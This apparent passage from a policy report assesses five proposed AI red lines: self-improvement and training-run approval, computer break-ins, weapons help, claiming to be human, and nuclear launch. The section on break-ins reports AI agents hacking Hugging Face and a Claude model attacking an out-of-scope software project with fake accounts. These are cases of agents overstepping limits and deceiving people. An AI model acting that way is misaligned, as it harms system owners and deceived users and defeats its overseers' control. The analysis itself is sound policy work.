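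Even this group was split on whether they wanted a red line. Field and colleagues also set a fairly low bar by defining a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments if crossed. Support for an outright prohibition may well have been lower.

The study is useful mainly for the participants' reasons. It can't be used to estimate how common these views are, because Field and colleagues found many of the 182 people they invited through relevant papers, workshops and personal contacts, and only 25 agreed to take part. One researcher sorted the answers into themes, and Claude classified positions for the charts.

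One objection came from a forecasting researcher, who told the interviewers that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Suppose governments banned any model that scored above 80 per cent on a test of AI research skills. A company could stop at 79 per cent, or train a model that did research well but took tests badly. A model that scored 85 per cent might be harmless if it had no access to computing power. This is a strong objection to limits based on scores, but it matters less for self-exfiltration, because the forbidden act is itself a large part of the danger.

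Participants also doubted that anyone could check compliance. A researcher at a leading company called the prospect "a nightmare". The study gives the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer and often makes it run faster. A ban on software that improves software would cover such tools, which programmers have used for decades. Some participants thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. That would be true of a rule for every computer, but less true of a rule for the largest developers, of which the study counted five.

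Outsiders still can't easily see what those few companies are doing. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and only a fifth expected a public release. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, also describes the companies' work on self-improving AI as secretive. Embedded evaluators could detect a breach, but Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful for its estimate. Brakel wants governments to invest in technology that verifies what AI hardware is doing, so that China and the United States could one day check compliance with a deal. Such technology might reveal a large training run, but probably not whether a person or a model had designed it.

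The remaining objection was about timing. A former employee of a leading company said that an early red line could hold back useful work, while a late one would be useless when people needed it. Another participant, from a leading company, predicted that researchers might reach a threshold such as automated AI research and find that it was "not that big of a deal", making earlier limits look silly. Events have partly supported this. If governments had drawn a line in the summer of 2025 at AI writing most of a company's code, Anthropic would have crossed it within a year, and no catastrophe would have followed. But a harmless crossing at 80 per cent is weak evidence of what would happen at 99 per cent, where the possible acceleration is twenty times greater.

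The gene-editing ban avoided the timing problem because legislators adopted it while nobody depended on the technology. For AI research that period is over, and the reward for breaking a limit is now large. Take METR's estimate and suppose that one company keeps its AI help while a rival gives it up. After three years, the first has made

3 × 1.7 ≈ 5

years of progress at the rival's pace and is two years ahead. If the help itself keeps improving, the lead grows faster. Six participants worried that the first organisation to automate its research would gain power that nobody else could match.

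Companies that ask for restraint have the same incentive. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who complained in June that Anthropic was using its top model for AI research while restricting others from doing so. Howard doesn't want anyone to slow self-improvement, but he argues that a company that wants to slow it and has the best model "should ensure your org can't use it".

Few companies will do that alone. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would support a pause only if its rivals stopped "under the same conditions". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, and doubted that Anthropic's call was genuine. President Trump said of AI at the UN in September, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

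### Reporting instead of forbidding

Several participants who doubted red lines preferred transparency. A researcher at a non-profit wanted "mandatory reporting and monitoring", so that people could see how automation was developing and decide what to do. Companies would have to report how much of their AI research they had automated and which models they used internally. They would also have to ensure that people could still oversee the work.

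According to the study's abstract, almost all participants favoured transparency. In the detailed results, only five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, though often without being asked about it. The two findings are compatible, since a person can want companies to publish more and also want a limit.

Reporting holds up well against the objections to red lines. Companies can report several imperfect measures at once, so a regulator doesn't have to treat any of them as an exact measure of the danger. Reporting also can't start too early, because it doesn't prohibit anything.

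Some reporting happens already. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Anthropic's promise in May to publish more about how AI tools had sped up its work. *When AI builds itself* followed a month later, with details that outsiders could not have found. But Anthropic chose which measures to publish, and it can stop whenever the figures become embarrassing or useful to competitors. A legal duty to report would fix both problems, but it would not make anybody act on the reports. A regulator who had watched the human share fall from 20 per cent to 10 would find it hard to justify intervening at 9.

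A former employee of a leading company gave the best reply in defense of red lines, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A clever supervisor can weigh the circumstances of each case, but a company can also lobby, confuse or outpace one. A crude rule applies in the same way whatever the company argues, and outsiders can predict the result. For catastrophic risks, that may justify losing some harmless research.

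But a crude rule needs something simple to look at, and the degree of automation is not simple. The start of a large training run is. It happens rarely, takes months to prepare and uses computing power that others can detect. A more workable line would therefore be:

"An AI system must not start a large training run that a named person has not approved."

Runs above a threshold in computing power would count as large. Before each one, an outside reviewer would examine how much of the design came from AI systems and whether people understood it. The remaining borderline case is an engineer who approves a plan written by a model after reading only that model's summary of it. The rule also doesn't cover improvements that need no large run, such as better tools for an existing model. It limits one dangerous step, so calling it a ban on recursive self-improvement would be inaccurate.

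The reporting duty can itself be a bright line. If every large developer has to publish the same figures by the same day each quarter, anyone can tell whether a developer has complied, even the dumb supervisor. Governments could also decide in advance that a developer that misses the deadline cannot begin its next large training run.

### Breaking into computers

The World Economic Forum list includes a ban on "unauthorized system access" by AI systems. One possible wording is:

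"An AI system must not enter, or try to enter, a computer without its owner's permission."

Permission is a better trigger for a rule against hacking than for one against self-replication, because it comes from the person the rule protects, so an agent cannot get round the rule by persuading its own operator. Hacking is also already a crime in many countries, so legislators would be extending a familiar prohibition.

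The difficult case is a break-in ordered by a government. The Council on Foreign Relations describes reports in June 2026 that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency to carry out offensive cyber operations with AI. The owners of the target computers presumably did not agree. A rule without exceptions would forbid this work, and the governments whose signatures matter most would probably refuse to sign. If the rule exempted governments, each one could decide for itself which attacks were exempt.

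A narrower rule might survive:

"An AI system must not try to break into any computer that a responsible person has not listed as a target beforehand."

A security tester would list the client's computers, and an intelligence agency would list its targets in secret. Even an agency that hacks every day has good reason to want its software to attack only listed targets, since an unplanned attack could expose an operation or start a conflict. Ordinary criminal law would still apply to whoever ordered an attack on a listed target.

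This line is easier to verify than a ban on copying because break-ins have victims. The owner of a hacked computer has a reason to look for evidence and complain. But many victims never notice, and those who do can rarely tell whether an AI system acted on its own or a person was using it. The developer's records could settle that, if the developer kept them and handed them over.

An agent could break in to gain data, money or computing power, or just to score better on a task. Agents have already crossed the line for such modest reasons. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test run, and in the July 2026 incident a Claude model attacked a real software project that was not part of its test. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three American state laws on advanced AI called such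 reports "a warning shot to us all". The leaders who signed the call published by the President of the Republic of Finland also mentioned systems that had exploited vulnerabilities. Both groups treated the incidents as alarming, so the norm has survived its first violations, but break-ins would soon seem normal if they happened every month.

### Help with weapons of mass destruction

The World Economic Forum wording forbids AI systems to "facilitate the development" of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons "by malicious actors". Hardly anyone disagrees with the aim, but its authors doubted the definition because it depends so much on who is using the system.

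Suppose a researcher asks how to make a virus grow better in human cells. The same answer may help a vaccine laboratory, mean nothing to someone with no training, and supply a missing step to a skilled attacker, and a model cannot identify who is asking. An attacker can also split a dangerous question into twenty innocent ones, or spread them across several models, so that no single answer crosses the line.

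Developers could try to measure whether a model helps by giving volunteers a harmless task that requires similar skills and letting only some of them use the model. But suppose 5 per cent of novices succeed without it and 10 per cent with it. With 50 people in each group, two or three would succeed without the model and five with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if a larger trial confirmed the result, governments would have to decide whether doubling a small probability of success violated the red line.

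A clearer rule would depend on the content of the answer and ignore the user's motives:

"An AI system must not give instructions for making any agent on an official list, except to laboratories that the government has approved."

This rule blocks some legitimate research by people outside approved laboratories. It also fails to cover new agents, which a capable model might help somebody invent. Adding detail would help with both problems, but a public list of exactly which steps are forbidden would help attackers. The details would therefore have to stay secret, and outsiders could no longer tell what the rule forbade.

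A developer can check conversations for violations when the model runs on its own servers. If someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer, there may be no record, and the first outside evidence of a violation could be an attack.

The line is much stronger on stability. An attacker might gain the ability to kill thousands of people, but a developer gains very little by helping, apart from fewer complaints from biologists about refused questions. No large group of customers wants the ban to end. Treaties already prohibit biological and chemical weapons, and the case for the ban gets stronger as models improve.

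Current models are close enough to the line that developers take it seriously. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. Whether ordinary answers about biology already cross the line depends on how it is defined. The ban on developing the weapons should stay absolute, but a standard of reasonable care is better suited to answers about biology, and regulators can tighten that standard as models improve.

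### Pretending to be human

The World Economic Forum authors would require AI systems to "disclose their non-human identity". That could mean announcing it at the start of every conversation or only admitting it when asked. A label on every message would be a nuisance and people would soon stop reading it. Denial is easier to define:

"An AI system must not claim to be human to anyone who sincerely wants to know."

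The word "sincerely" allows for fiction. A user who asks a chatbot to play a detective does not want it to interrupt the story when another character asks whether the detective is real. If the user has become attached to the character and sincerely asks the same question, the right answer is different, even though the wording may be the same. A developer could avoid having to judge sincerity by making the model step out of the story whenever this question comes up, which would spoil some fiction but prevent a good deal of harm.

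Email is a harder case. If an assistant drafts a reply and its owner reads and sends it, most people would regard the message as the owner's. But an assistant that answers a hundred messages in its owner's name while the owner sleeps has claimed to be human in every signature, though nobody asked whether it was. The wording above allows this. Stricter wording would require such assistants to sign as themselves, and many owners would object.

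This is the easiest of the five candidates to check. A regulator or journalist can call a company, ask whether the voice is human and record the reply. They can repeat the test hundreds of times without access to the company's records. The test works less well against fraudsters, who change accounts often and don't advertise.

The gain from each lie is small but adds up. Suppose a company makes a million sales calls, and 2 per cent of people buy when they think the caller is human but only 1 per cent when they know it is a machine. At $50 profit per sale, lying earns an extra

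1,000,000 × 0.01 × $50 = $500,000.

A modest fine could remove that profit, since detection is cheap.

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to design systems that tell people they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. In practice, people often aren't told. The Claude model in the July 2026 incident used fake accounts, and the American state legislators mention agents that tried to trick people into installing malicious software. People may also care less about disclosure as they get used to dealing with machines. The rule should be law, but a ban without exceptions is hard to justify, because most violations do limited harm that courts can put right and the worst, such as fraud, are already crimes.

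### AI control of nuclear launch

Governments have come closest to agreeing on this line, with the American and Chinese statement of 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. A short version would be:

"No AI system may order or carry out a nuclear launch unless an authorised person has decided to launch."

The central case is very clear, and even one unauthorised launch would be unacceptable. But a president's decision depends on what the warning system reports. If an AI system warns of incoming missiles and recommends a response, and the president has six minutes to choose, a person still decides but may have no independent way to judge whether the system is right. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly treated a computer warning of American missiles as a false alarm. An officer who had seen an AI system be right a thousand times might believe a false warning.

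The wording does not cover this case, and a ban on all AI in warning systems would probably fail, because better analysis can also prevent false alarms. A useful addition would require a second warning source that does not rely on the same model. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Jackson works, has a project on how militaries will integrate advanced AI into nuclear command, control and communications.

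Verifying that a state keeps a human decision in its nuclear command system is close to impossible. These systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, partly because an enemy who understood them could disable them. An inspector who saw that the software required a human decision could not know whether it still did the next day. Foreign governments would depend on spies and defectors, and might not discover a violation until a launch.

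Yet the line may hold without much verification, because leaders have reasons to obey it whatever their rivals do. They rarely want to give away their most important power, and a mistaken launch would probably destroy their own country. A country that crossed the line would gain speed and could still threaten retaliation if its leaders were killed. The Soviet Union wanted the second advantage badly enough to build Perimeter, a system for passing on launch orders after an attack had killed the leadership, but it reportedly kept officers in a bunker to take the final step.

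No state is known to have given an AI system control of a launch. The greatest pressure to do so would come from faster missiles and from suspicion that a rival had already automated its response. Neither government could reassure the other by opening its command system to inspection.

### The five verdicts

| Candidate | Clarity | Verifiability | Stability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | Poor: automation rises by degrees and each measure gives a different answer | Poor: the work happens inside a few companies, which can withhold the evidence | Poor: a company that breaks the limit gains a growing lead | Not ready to be a red line. Require regular reports, and forbid AI systems to start large training runs without approval |
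| Breaking into computers | Good, if someone must list the targets beforehand | Fair: victims may notice, but can seldom identify an AI system | Good for attacks nobody ordered; poor for attacks by governments | A strong red line against unlisted targets, though agents have already crossed it |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Poor: the same answer can be harmless or deadly | Fair for hosted models; very poor for downloadable ones | Good: almost nobody wants the ban to end | Keep the ban on the weapons absolute, and regulate models' answers by a standard that can tighten |
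| Impersonating a human | Good for a direct denial; poor for role-play and email | Good: anyone can ask and record the answer | Fair: people may stop caring | A good bright line for ordinary law, but too little harm in most cases for a red line |
| AI control of nuclear launch | Good for the final decision; poor for the warnings behind it | Very poor: command systems are secret | Good while leaders want to keep the decision | A red line worth having even without inspection, with a separate rule for warning systems |
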